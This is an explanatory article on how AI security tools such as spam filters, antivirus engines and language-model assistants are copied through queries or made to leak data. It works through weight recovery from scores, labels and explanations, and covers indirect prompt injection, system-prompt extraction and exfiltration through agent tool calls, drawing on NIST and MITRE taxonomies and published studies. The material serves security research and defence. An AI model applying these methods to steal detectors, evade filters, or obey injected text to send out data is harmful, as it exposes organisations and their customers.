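# Model theft and data exfiltration through AI-driven security systems

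## What AI security tools do and what can be taken from them

An AI security tool is a product that uses a trained model to detect, judge or respond to threats. Organisations use these tools to monitor email, files, network traffic and the text that goes in and out of chatbots. The tools have become targets themselves because they hold a model that the vendor paid to build, data that often belongs to customers, and the rules for what the tool blocks. Taking the model is called model theft, while data exfiltration is moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

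### How a filter scores an email

A company's accounts department might receive an email with an invoice for office chairs and a request for payment by noon. Before anyone sees the email, the mail server passes it to a filter.

The filter's core is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "malicious" and "clean". A classifier works on numbers, so the software first turns the message into features, which are numbers that describe it. Suppose there are four features, far fewer than a real filter uses, with made-up values. The running total starts at −3.0. A sender's domain less than thirty days old adds 1.8, a link whose visible text differs from its real destination adds 1.5, each urgent phrase adds 0.4, and earlier correspondence with the sender subtracts 2.0.

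The chair invoice comes from a new domain, has a mismatched link and two urgent phrases, and nobody at the company has ever written to the sender. The total is

z = −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.5 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.1

and the logistic function, a standard formula, squeezes that total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75

The values 1.8, 1.5, 0.4, −2.0 and −3.0 are the model's weights, and anyone who has them has the model. The vendor collected a large number of messages that people had labeled malicious or clean, and a training algorithm adjusted the weights until the scores matched those labels as closely as possible.

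The threshold determines whether a score of 0.75 counts as malicious. If the company quarantines everything above 0.7, the invoice is quarantined; if it quarantines only above 0.9, the invoice reaches the inbox. The final verdict, "malicious" or "clean", is called the label. The choice of threshold mostly determines which mistakes the detector makes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. At a company that receives 50,000 harmless messages a day, a rate of 1 per cent means 500 are wrongly flagged, and a rate of 0.1 per cent means 50. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but lets more attacks in. This trade-off is harder for security products than for most, because they need few misses and few false alarms at once. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute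 of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that trying to meet all such demands together leaves models more open to attack.

Scores reveal much more than labels. If someone removes the mismatched link and resubmits the invoice, the total falls to −0.4 and the score to 0.40. Anyone who sees both scores can invert the logistic formula and find that the link added 1.5 to the total. With only labels, they would see the verdict change from malicious to clean if the threshold is 0.7, and no change if it is 0.9.

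### How an assistant differs

A language-model assistant handles the same email differently. The software around the model assembles one long text, usually starting with the system prompt. This contains the operator's standing instructions, which users do not normally see. The analyst's question follows, then the email, then anything else the software has looked up. The model generates its answer as a continuation of this text.

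The assistant receives its operator's instructions and the sender's email in one stream of text, and the model may follow either. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this shared stream, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. The words of the chair invoice could only raise or lower the filter's score, but an email can also give the assistant instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by placing instructions in text that the assistant will read as data. Developers train models to rank some sources above others, and they mark off untrusted text, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged that no current measure protected fully and suggested that designers plan for injection to succeed.

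The damage from a successful attack would depend on what the assistant can access. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system picks passages from a company's documents and adds them to the model's input. Many are also agents, meaning that software runs the model in a loop and lets its output call functions that search logs, open tickets or send messages. While a filter checking an invoice has access only to that invoice, an assistant may have access to the whole mailbox and be able to write to people outside the company.

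### The main tools

Email filters, antivirus engines and intrusion detection systems are mostly classifiers. An antivirus engine uses features of a file, such as its structure, the system functions it calls or what it does when it runs. Part of the model is often stored on the customer's computer. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic or activity on machines. Some are trained on labelled attacks, while others learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alert when traffic departs from it.

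Assistants in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts, are language models with tools. They summarise alerts, fetch the relevant logs and, in some products, take action such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. AI code reviewers read proposed changes to software and comment on flaws. These changes may come from strangers, as they do in any open-source project, and the reviewers can often read the rest of the repository too.

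Guardrails are filters around a language model that block certain requests or answers. Some are small classifiers with a score and a threshold, like the email filter, and others are language models with their own prompts. Vassilev and colleagues warn that guardrails built on language models can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

### Three things to take

The first target is the model. A thief can steal the weights or train a copy, called a surrogate, on the original's answers (model extraction). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy a "substitute model" and its closeness to the original "fidelity". The survey notes that a cloud service has some protection because it shows only inputs and outputs, but an attacker can use those to train the copy. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue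 of attack techniques against AI systems that MITRE still updates, lists as motives free use of a paid service and the chance to test attacks on an offline copy, where the victim is unlikely to notice.

The second target is data. Training records may include customers' real emails or files that clients submitted for analysis, and the model's behaviour can retain traces of them. The files a tool reads in its daily work can leak through its access to them, even if the model has memorised nothing. Attackers can also take credentials, the passwords and keys that let an agent log in to other systems. MITRE observes that these are often kept in the agent's configuration files for convenience, although safer stores exist. Passwords in internal documents can also end up in the collection that a retrieval system searches.

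The third target is the defence itself: detection rules, thresholds, lists of trusted senders and the assistant's hidden instructions. These may amount to a few kilobytes, but they could be worth more to an intruder than the model because they show directly what the tool ignores. The hidden instructions are also poorly protected. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

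### What counts as a gap

A gap here is a place where a product gives out more of its model, data or defence than its job requires, or where nobody would notice if it did. Many gaps are not bugs in the usual sense, since every part of the product may be working as designed.

Some leaks occur through the system's output. MITRE has an entry for model outputs, such as class scores, that the system does not need and the user was never meant to have, but that appear in logs or in replies to other software. Other leaks occur because an agent may hold permissions that its user lacks, so the user can get a file they have no right to open by asking the agent for it. The simplest kind of leak is a readable file that contains weights, keys or a system prompt.

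The last kind of gap is monitoring the wrong thing. A company may look for large transfers to unfamiliar servers while its AI assistant sends out customer records in the body of an ordinary email. MITRE describes this pattern, in which sensitive data leaves inside a tool call that looks legitimate. Similarly, counting queries per account can miss someone who copies a model using many accounts.

### Theft, evasion and poisoning

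Evasion means getting a harmful item past a detector. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Neither takes anything out of the product, so neither is theft, though people often conflate the three when discussing AI security.

Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as often a step towards other attacks, because someone who knows the weights can compute which small change to an item will flip the verdict. But evasion does not depend on theft. They also report that recent methods can fool a classifier with typically under 1,000 queries and no knowledge of how it works internally. Real attackers may use even simpler methods. In one study they cite, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing web pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation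 method. The study covers a single product and leaves out samples the detector confidently misclassified, but it is evidence against the assumption that evasion usually requires a stolen model.

Poisoning attacks a model through the data it learns from. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier, which kept learning from new mail. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks by the direction of influence: from data to model in poisoning, from model to data in membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data), and from one model to another in extraction. They also collect evidence that one attack can help or hinder another: poisoned data can make a model leak more about its training records, while a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) can make later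 extraction less effective.

### The names in use

The table below matches the main attack classes to their names in the two taxonomies. It omits the prefixes of the official identifiers, which are "NISTAML" for NIST and "AML" for MITRE. MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, and reserves Realized for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

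| Attack class | Name in Vassilev and colleagues | Name and rating in MITRE's catalogue | Access needed | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by query | Model Extraction (.031) | Extract AI Model (T0024.002), Realized | Queries and their answers | A surrogate, or details of the weights and design |
| Stealing the model file | No entry | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025), Realized | The device, server or storage that holds the file | The weights themselves |
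| Membership inference | Membership Inference (.033) | Infer Training Data Membership (T0024.000), Feasible | Queries; labels alone can be enough | Whether a record was in the training data |
| Rebuilding training records | Reconstruction (.032) | Invert AI Model (T0024.001), Feasible | Queries, usually with scores | An approximation of training data |
| Drawing text out of a language model | Data Extraction (.038) | LLM Data Leakage (T0057), Demonstrated | Queries | Passages from training data or connected documents |
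| Taking hidden instructions | Prompt Extraction (.035) | Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056), Feasible | Queries, or a readable configuration file | The system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001), Demonstrated | Control of some text that the assistant will read | Influence over what the assistant does next |
| Sending data out through an assistant | Compromising connected resources (.039) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086), Realized | A successful injection, or a malicious tool | Files, messages or credentials |
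| Evasion | Evasion (.022) | Evade AI Model (T0015), Realized | Control of the submitted item; queries help | Nothing taken; a harmful item gets through |
| Poisoning | Data Poisoning (.013) | Training Data Poisoning (T0020), Realized | Control of part of the training data | Nothing taken; the model learns errors |

The empty cell is deliberate, because Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity. Their scheme therefore has no name for the most complete form of model theft. They classify extraction under "privacy compromises", where most security people would say "confidentiality". The maturity ratings look uneven in places. For example, extracting a system prompt is rated Feasible, while a neighbouring entry for discovering one is rated Demonstrated.

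### A hard case: the customer who keeps a record

Suppose a customer buys an antivirus product, runs it on 200,000 files and records every verdict. The customer paid for those verdicts, and the product would be useless without them. By the definition above there is no gap, and the record by itself is not theft. Many customers keep such records for audits or to compare products.

The vendor could object that the record is all a copier needs. MITRE describes extraction in two steps. The attacker collects the model's answers into a dataset, then uses them as labels to train a separate model that imitates the first. An auditor also does the first step, so it is sensible to draw the line between auditing and copying at the training. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues fits this case less well, since it defines extraction as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters, and a list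 of verdicts reveals little about either. A model trained on that list might have a very different design and still agree with the original on nearly every file.

Drawing the line there is awkward for the vendor, which doesn't see the training because it happens later on someone else's machine. If the engine runs entirely on the customer's computer, the vendor may not see the queries either.

If the same product also wrote a score for each file to a log that no customer needs, that would be a gap even if every customer were honest. Removing the scores would close the gap and slow copying, but a surrogate could still learn from the labels alone, which the product has to provide. A licence may forbid this training and a court may rule on it, but neither taxonomy settles whether it is allowed.

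## Copying a model by asking it questions

The customer with 200,000 recorded verdicts could use them to train a model that imitates the antivirus engine. In model extraction, the target is a function f that turns an input x into an answer f(x). The attacker chooses inputs, records the answers and uses them to build a second function g, the surrogate, that behaves like f. How well this works depends on what counts as behaving like f and on how much each answer reveals about f.

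### Copying the decisions or doing the job

Most later work uses a distinction from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A copy has high accuracy if it does the task well, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the target, errors included. For a detector that returns labels:

accuracy of g = Pr[g(x) = y]

fidelity of g = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

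Here x is an input drawn at random from some population and y is its true label. Agreement is fidelity measured on a sample of test inputs.

An accurate copy of a model differs from a faithful one wherever the original makes mistakes. If a malware detector misses one family of password stealers, an accurate copy would catch that family, while a faithful copy would miss it too. A competitor who wants a cheap detector would prefer the accurate copy, but an intruder would prefer the faithful one, because whatever it misses will probably get past the original as well. Jagielski and colleagues call these two motives theft and reconnaissance.

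The strictest goal that queries allow is functional equivalence, where g(x) = f(x) for every input. Queries cannot show that the weights are identical, because in many networks, reordering the neurons doesn't change the output, nor does doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it. Even functional equivalence can take too many queries to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that give a non-zero answer on only a tiny fraction of inputs. An attacker needs on the order of p^k queries to find those inputs, where p is the number of values an input feature can take and k grows with the network's width. With 256 values and k = 4, that is about 4 billion queries. This is a worst case, and ordinary trained networks may be much easier to copy. But a planted backdoor also affects behaviour on very few inputs, so a copy could easily lack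 it.

### From spam filters to prediction services

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who sends messages to a test account and watches which ones the filter blocks. The spammer wants a message that gets through with as few changed words as possible, and needs to learn only enough about the filter to find one, not to model it perfectly.

They proved that finding a message that passes a filter can be much easier than copying the filter. If the features of a linear filter are continuous numbers, an attacker can estimate every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of queries per weight that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word is present, deciding whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Their algorithm can still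 find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. When the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half the time, the resulting message needed at most 17 per cent more word changes than the minimum possible. The attack failed at the outset in 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, because swapping words in the body never changed the filter's classification. The filters also flagged 10 per cent of legitimate mail, far more than most companies would tolerate, so I would not apply these counts to a modern product.

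*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on cloud services that sold predictions. These services returned each label with a confidence score given to many decimal places. The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them using only the queries open to any customer. Copying a logistic regression model at Amazon took 650 queries and cost 7 cents, and copying a decision tree at BigML took 1,150 queries. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

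### A filter with three features

For a logistic model with two classes, the method is school algebra. Take a filter with three features, weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and an offset of −1:

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The attacker knows the formula's form but none of its four numbers. Inverting the logistic function turns each score back into the total z, so each scored answer gives one linear equation. Four well-chosen queries are enough:

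| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Score | z = ln(score / (1 − score)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | The offset is −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | The first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | The second weight is −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | The third weight is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average for their two-class logistic models and never more than 113. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so weights learned from a hundred million emails can be copied as quickly as weights learned from a thousand. Rounding the scores gives little protection here. With scores rounded to two decimals, the same four queries give weights of 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51 and an offset of −0.99.

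Now suppose the filter returns only a label, "malicious" when the score exceeds 0.5 and "clean" otherwise. The attacker has to search for the boundary, where z = 0. With the other features at 0, the filter returns "clean" at x₁ = 0 and "malicious" at x₁ = 3, so the attacker tests the midpoint, 1.5. It is malicious, as is the next midpoint, 0.75. The next two are 0.375, which is clean, and 0.5625, which is malicious, so the boundary lies between them. Each midpoint query halves the range, adding one bit of precision. After twenty of these queries, the range is about 0.000003 wide, around the true boundary at 0.5.

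The same search on the third feature finds a crossing at 2. The second feature has a negative weight, so raising it from zero only makes the verdict safer. The attacker starts instead from the malicious input (1, 0, 0) and raises x₂ until the verdict flips, at 1. The three crossings give three equations:

0.5w₁ + b = 0, 2w₃ + b = 0, w₁ + w₂ + b = 0

There are four unknowns, so one degree of freedom remains. An offset of −1 gives the true weights, while an offset of −2 gives 4, −2 and 1. Both filters label every input identically, although they score (1, 0, 0) at 0.73 and 0.88. Labels therefore determine the weights only up to scale. They also can't separate the offset from the threshold, since the true weights with an offset of 0 and a threshold of 0.73 would produce the same labels. This ambiguity doesn't hinder an attacker interested in evasion, who only needs to predict the labels.

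The search took about 60 queries, compared with four using scores. On real datasets, Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores.

### The general method

Few detectors are this simple, and an attacker often does not know the design. Attackers usually train a surrogate, or copy, of the model instead. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) describes this as a loop of generating queries, sending them and updating the copy.

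The attacker first needs inputs, which can be real items of the kind the target handles, unrelated items or artificial ones. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 surrogates against each of three image classifiers, varying the data, the design and the number of queries. Attacks worked better when the attacker's images were more complex than the target's training images, and worse when they were simpler. The experiments covered only images, but if the result holds for security tools, a broad public collection of malware would be more useful to an attacker than a narrow one.

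The target's answers to these inputs then serve as training labels. Training adjusts the surrogate to minimise the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

loss = −Σ f(x) · log g(x)

The sum runs over all the queries and classes. If the target gives a file a 0.9 probability of being malicious, the loss for that file is lowest when the surrogate also gives 0.9. The surrogate can have a different design from the target. Liang and colleagues found that the choice of design had a limited effect when copying commercial services, and that starting from a model already trained on public data mattered more.

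In the last step, the attacker uses the surrogate to choose the next queries. If the surrogate scores one file at 0.98 and another at 0.52, the second is the better query, because the target's answer will show which side of the boundary the file lies on. The answer on the first would probably confirm what the surrogate has already learned. Choosing the uncertain cases is called active learning. Tramèr and colleagues spread their queries over several rounds and retrained after each. For two-class logistic models that returned only labels, an average of 827 queries produced a copy that matched the target on more than 99 per cent of tested inputs.

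Active learning helps less than its reputation suggests. In the same study, it did little better than random queries when the target was a neural network. Liang and colleagues found that it brought only marginal savings on commercial services and sometimes made the copy worse.

Unlabelled data can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that classified photographs of house numbers with 97.4 per cent accuracy. A surrogate trained on 250 of the model's answers and many unlabelled photographs reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, while ordinary training with 4,000 answers reached 94.3 per cent. The experiment generously assumed that the attacker had the target's own training photographs and lacked only the labels. Liang and colleagues found a smaller gain when they used this technique on commercial services.

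### Why scores and explanations leak more

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) bounds the information in one label at log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. A verdict of "malicious" or "clean" therefore carries at most one bit. A score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon returned in 2016, can carry about 53. Many of those bits may not be useful, but a score also shows how far an input lies from the boundary, so an attacker learns something even from an easy case. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared scores with labels found that scores produced better copies.

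Scores can reveal a decision tree in a different way. A tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf, and each leaf has its own label and score. A score such as 0.8731 may belong to only one leaf and so identify it. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature at a time and watched for changes in the score, which revealed the tests on the path to that leaf. Cutting the scores to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on some trees, because more leaves then had the same score.

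Explanations can leak even more. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) discusses two common kinds. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision, so it reveals a point near the decision boundary. A feature-importance explanation shows how much each feature contributed, and for neural networks it often exposes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input.

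For the three-feature filter, one counterfactual gives the attacker everything that the 60 labels did. The filter labels (1, 0, 0) "malicious", and the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.619, 0.190, −0.095). The change between them is (−0.381, 0.190, −0.095), which is proportional to the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 with the signs reversed. The new point lies on the boundary, which fixes the offset. A gradient returned with the score reveals even more, because that single answer is enough to recover the whole model. For this filter the gradient equals score × (1 − score) × weights, or (0.393, −0.197, 0.098) at the same input. Dividing by score × (1 − score), here 0.7311 × 0.2689, recovers the weights exactly, and the score then gives the offset.

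Real explanations are usually rougher, and in a neural network they describe the model's behavior only near one input. But attackers can still train a copy on them. Ezzeddine describes a method in which the attacker requests a counterfactual, then the counterfactual of that counterfactual, to get a pair of training examples on opposite sides of the boundary. Even from a plain note such as "quarantined because the sender's domain is new", an attacker can learn that the feature exists and which way it affects the decision. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, had to assume that their attacker could guess the features.

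### Recovering a network's weights exactly

Researchers have also tried to calculate a neural network's weights instead of training an imitation, mostly for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. The graph of such a network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where one neuron switches on or off.

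A network with a single input and the output 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) has a slope of 0 below x = 2 and 6 above it. An attacker who sees the raw output can find where the slope changes and measure the change, which gives the product of the two weights, 3 and 2. The network max(0, 6x − 12) has the same output, so the attacker can't determine the individual weights, but either version works as a copy. With many inputs, the change in slope where a neuron switches on or off gives the direction of that neuron's weights, except for the sign, which takes a separate step to find. The attacker recovers the first layer this way and then uses it to reach the next.

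*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to a 1994 proof that the output of one type of network determines its weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries in less than an hour. Their method for finding the signs of the weights took exponentially longer as networks grew, and in practice nobody recovered more than about three layers. Liu and colleagues removed several obstacles and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons each. The copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73 per cent of the input space.

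That attack needs raw numerical outputs. An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes and has to follow the decision boundary, which bends where a neuron switches on or off. In 2025, researchers claimed a method that does this in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputed this. Some neurons are active for almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees them switch, and finding a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Leaving out even one such neuron causes a noticeable error. The paper proposes working out the missing weights from their effects in deeper layers.

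Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then completed the attack on trained networks using only labels. Their main advance is finding the signs from measurements the attacker has already collected. In a test that supplied error-free measurements, this method got 506 of 510 signs right. In networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, the full attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active.

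The attack took about 5 billion queries for the smaller networks, which have roughly 13,500 parameters, and around 100 billion for a larger one. Tramèr and colleagues measured a tenth of a second per query at Amazon, and at that rate 5 billion queries sent one after another would take about 16 years. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to submit any list of numbers as input. Someone who sends real files to an antivirus engine cannot choose those numbers freely, because the engine computes them from the file. Exact recovery from labels is therefore possible in principle but, on present evidence, not a practical way to copy a deployed detector.

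*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that labels-only attacks had been extended to one type of convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, but that attacking a widespread variant with "max-pooling" layers was still an open problem.

### One layer of a language model

Language models are far too large for these methods, but an attacker can recover part of one from its outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under 20 dollars. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo's internal representation and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries.

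The final layer turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into one raw score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary:

z = W · h

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension, d, of 2. Each answer is a list of five numbers, and each list is a mixture of the two columns of the model's final weight matrix, W. Once the attacker has two answers that are not multiples of each other, every later answer is a combination of them. The attacker can therefore find d by counting the independent answers, and can recover W, up to a change of coordinates, from the space they span. The same method works on real models, which have tens of thousands of tokens and a d in the thousands. It gave a d of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage.

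*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the last normalisation step places the internal numbers on a sphere, so that the outputs lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation or reflection. The paper also shows that the shape of the outputs can reveal a bottleneck one layer further down. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's width, depth and total parameter count when the provider reveals only the log-probability of the token the model produced. None of this yields a working copy. To get a model's abilities, an attacker has to train another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

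### Why agreement can mislead

Papers on extraction usually report agreement, and for security tools the figure can be almost meaningless. Suppose 1 file in 100 is malicious and the target is a perfect detector. A "copy" that always answers "harmless" agrees with it 99 per cent of the time. The table compares this with a real surrogate on 10,000 files:

| | Always "harmless" | Real surrogate |
|---|---|---|
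| Repeats the target's 100 "malicious" verdicts | 0 | 90 |
| Repeats the target's 9,900 "harmless" verdicts | 9,900 | 9,810 |
| Overall agreement | 99% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, separates the two copies, but the first two rows are more informative. A study of a detector should report both rows, along with the number of queries, the kind of answer the attacker saw and the share of malicious items in the test set.

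How closely a copy appears to match its target also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier on the target's own training images, with the target's answers as labels. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images, but on only 67 per cent of images altered to fool the target and 60 per cent of random noise. An intruder rehearsing an attack needs the copy to match on altered inputs, so agreement on ordinary ones could overstate the danger. Ito and colleagues' copied networks agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the count of recovered neurons is better evidence that the attack worked.

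High agreement does not show that an attacker has recovered the weights either. In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, the attack had some inside access to the target. When they ran the step that finds the signs without access to the true weights, the signs became less accurate but final agreement stayed high.

A copy used for reconnaissance needs to reproduce the target's errors. Suppose a target is right on 92 per cent of a test set, a copy agrees with it on 90 per cent, and both are right on 88 per cent. The remaining 2 points of agreement are shared mistakes, so the copy has reproduced only a quarter of the target's 8 points of error. This calculation requires the share of cases where both models are right, which Oliynyk and colleagues call joint accuracy and propose reporting. They found that copies reproduced the target's correct answers far better than its mistakes. An intruder looking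 for malware that the target misses may therefore learn much less from a copy than its overall agreement suggests.

Much agreement also arises without copying, because two good models of the same task will agree on most inputs. A fair test therefore includes, for comparison, a model trained without any of the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues ran such a test on an image classifier trained on a billion private photographs. On a lenient measure that counts each model's top five guesses, a model trained only on public labels agreed with the target 95.1 per cent of the time. Training on the target's answers to about 1.3 million queries raised this to 96.2 per cent.

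## Copies made of email filters, antivirus and guardrails

Researchers have copied an email filter, at least eleven antivirus products and the guardrails of three chatbots while customers were still using them. They saw scores from the email filter, only labels from the antivirus products and written answers from the chatbots.

### Scores in the email headers

Every email carries headers, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint, which sells email filtering to organisations, used to add a header with its spam filter's scores to the messages it processed. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that trained a "copy-cat" model on a collection of these scored messages.

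Outsiders do not normally see the headers on someone else's mail, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the scores reached them. If a message was sent to a nonexistent address, the filter might still pass it to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender as undeliverable. The returned message could have the scores in its header, so a sender could collect them without being a Proofpoint customer.

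In March 2020 MITRE published the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 in its public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint replied that the copied score mattered less than it appeared to from the entry, because it was an interim value from an engine called MLX and the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX looked only for spam, not viruses or other malware. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so old scores would not describe it. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low, and MITRE's entry has the same rating.

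Proofpoint offered customers two configuration fixes. It recommended turning on recipient verification, which stops mail to non-existent addresses before it reaches the server that would return it. Customers could also stop adding the header, which they mostly used to see the scores in other software. Proofpoint said that removing it did not affect how well the product worked.

Proofpoint's separate scoring of each recipient's mail is a real obstacle to copying, because a copy trained on one mailbox may be wrong about the next. Its point about the interim score is weaker, because if that score affects the final verdict at all, someone who can improve it will sometimes change the verdict too. The five-minute updates would make a copy obsolete only if they changed what it had learned, and a new rule against a single spam campaign might leave most of that intact. Proofpoint gave no measurement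 of how quickly a copy went out of date.

It is also unclear how much harm the copy could do. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the researchers used what they learned from the copy to get malicious emails past the live system. MITRE says only that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". A better score from one engine does not guarantee delivery if another engine makes the decision. The severity rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leak of the scores but not any malicious mail that the leak might help to deliver.

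### Antivirus products that return only labels

Antivirus products usually report only whether a file is malicious or clean. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, tested whether those labels are enough to copy the products. They started with three malware classifiers that anyone can download, one trained on 600,000 files and the other two on a collection of 20 million. The copying program received only labels and could make up to 25,000 queries.

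The best copies agreed with the three originals on 97.8, 99.1 and 98.9 per cent of the test files. At least half of those files were malicious, so a copy that always answered "harmless" would have scored 50 per cent or less. But these copies had the unusual advantage of receiving each file's true label as an input, even during the test. Repeating that label would have given agreement of 96.5, 98.9 and 98.7 per cent, because that is how often the originals were right. Another type of copy, built from decision trees, had to learn everything from the originals' answers and still reached 97.3, 98.9 and 98.7 per cent, which is better evidence that those answers are enough to make a copy.

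Choosing uncertain files as queries helped more here than in the studies of image classifiers and cloud services. The tree-based copy of the first classifier reached 90.8 per cent agreement when the queries were random and 97.3 per cent when they were chosen. The source of the files also affected the results. When Rigaki and Garcia queried and tested the two larger classifiers with files from another collection, the best agreement fell to about 96 per cent.

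The researchers then copied four commercial antivirus products, which they picked from a ranking of the best products for home users and did not name. They ran each one on a virtual machine with no internet connection and had it scan files without opening them. These products were a harder target because the researchers did not know which features they used, and a scan could involve fixed signatures and hand-written rules as well as a trained model. Even so, after at most 4,000 queries per product, the best copies agreed with the four products on 97.4, 99.0, 98.6 and 96.9 per cent of test files.

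Much of that agreement did not come from the products' answers. The most successful method also trained the copy on a large public dataset of files with true labels, giving the product's answers a weight of 0.8 and the public labels 0.2. The same basic network, trained only on 4,000 of a product's answers, never exceeded 83 per cent agreement. Giving the best method the full set of about 140,000 answers made almost no difference. The copy may be closer to a good malware detector that shares some of the product's behaviour than to a replica of the product.

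### Finding the bytes behind a verdict

An antivirus product's label shows that it found something in a file, but not where. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AVHunter, a system that also identifies which bytes a verdict depends on. The researchers tested it on 11 products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, McAfee and the open-source scanner ClamAV. Their dataset contained 241,070 files, half of them malicious and none larger than 1 MB.

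For each malicious file, AVHunter had the product scan altered versions and recorded which changes stopped the product from detecting it. This took an average of 66.5 scans per file, or roughly 8 million scans per product for about 120,000 malicious files. Rigaki and Garcia used 4,000. The products ran on the researchers' own computer and did not limit the number of scans. At the reported average of 1.9 seconds per malicious file, the work would take less than three days per product.

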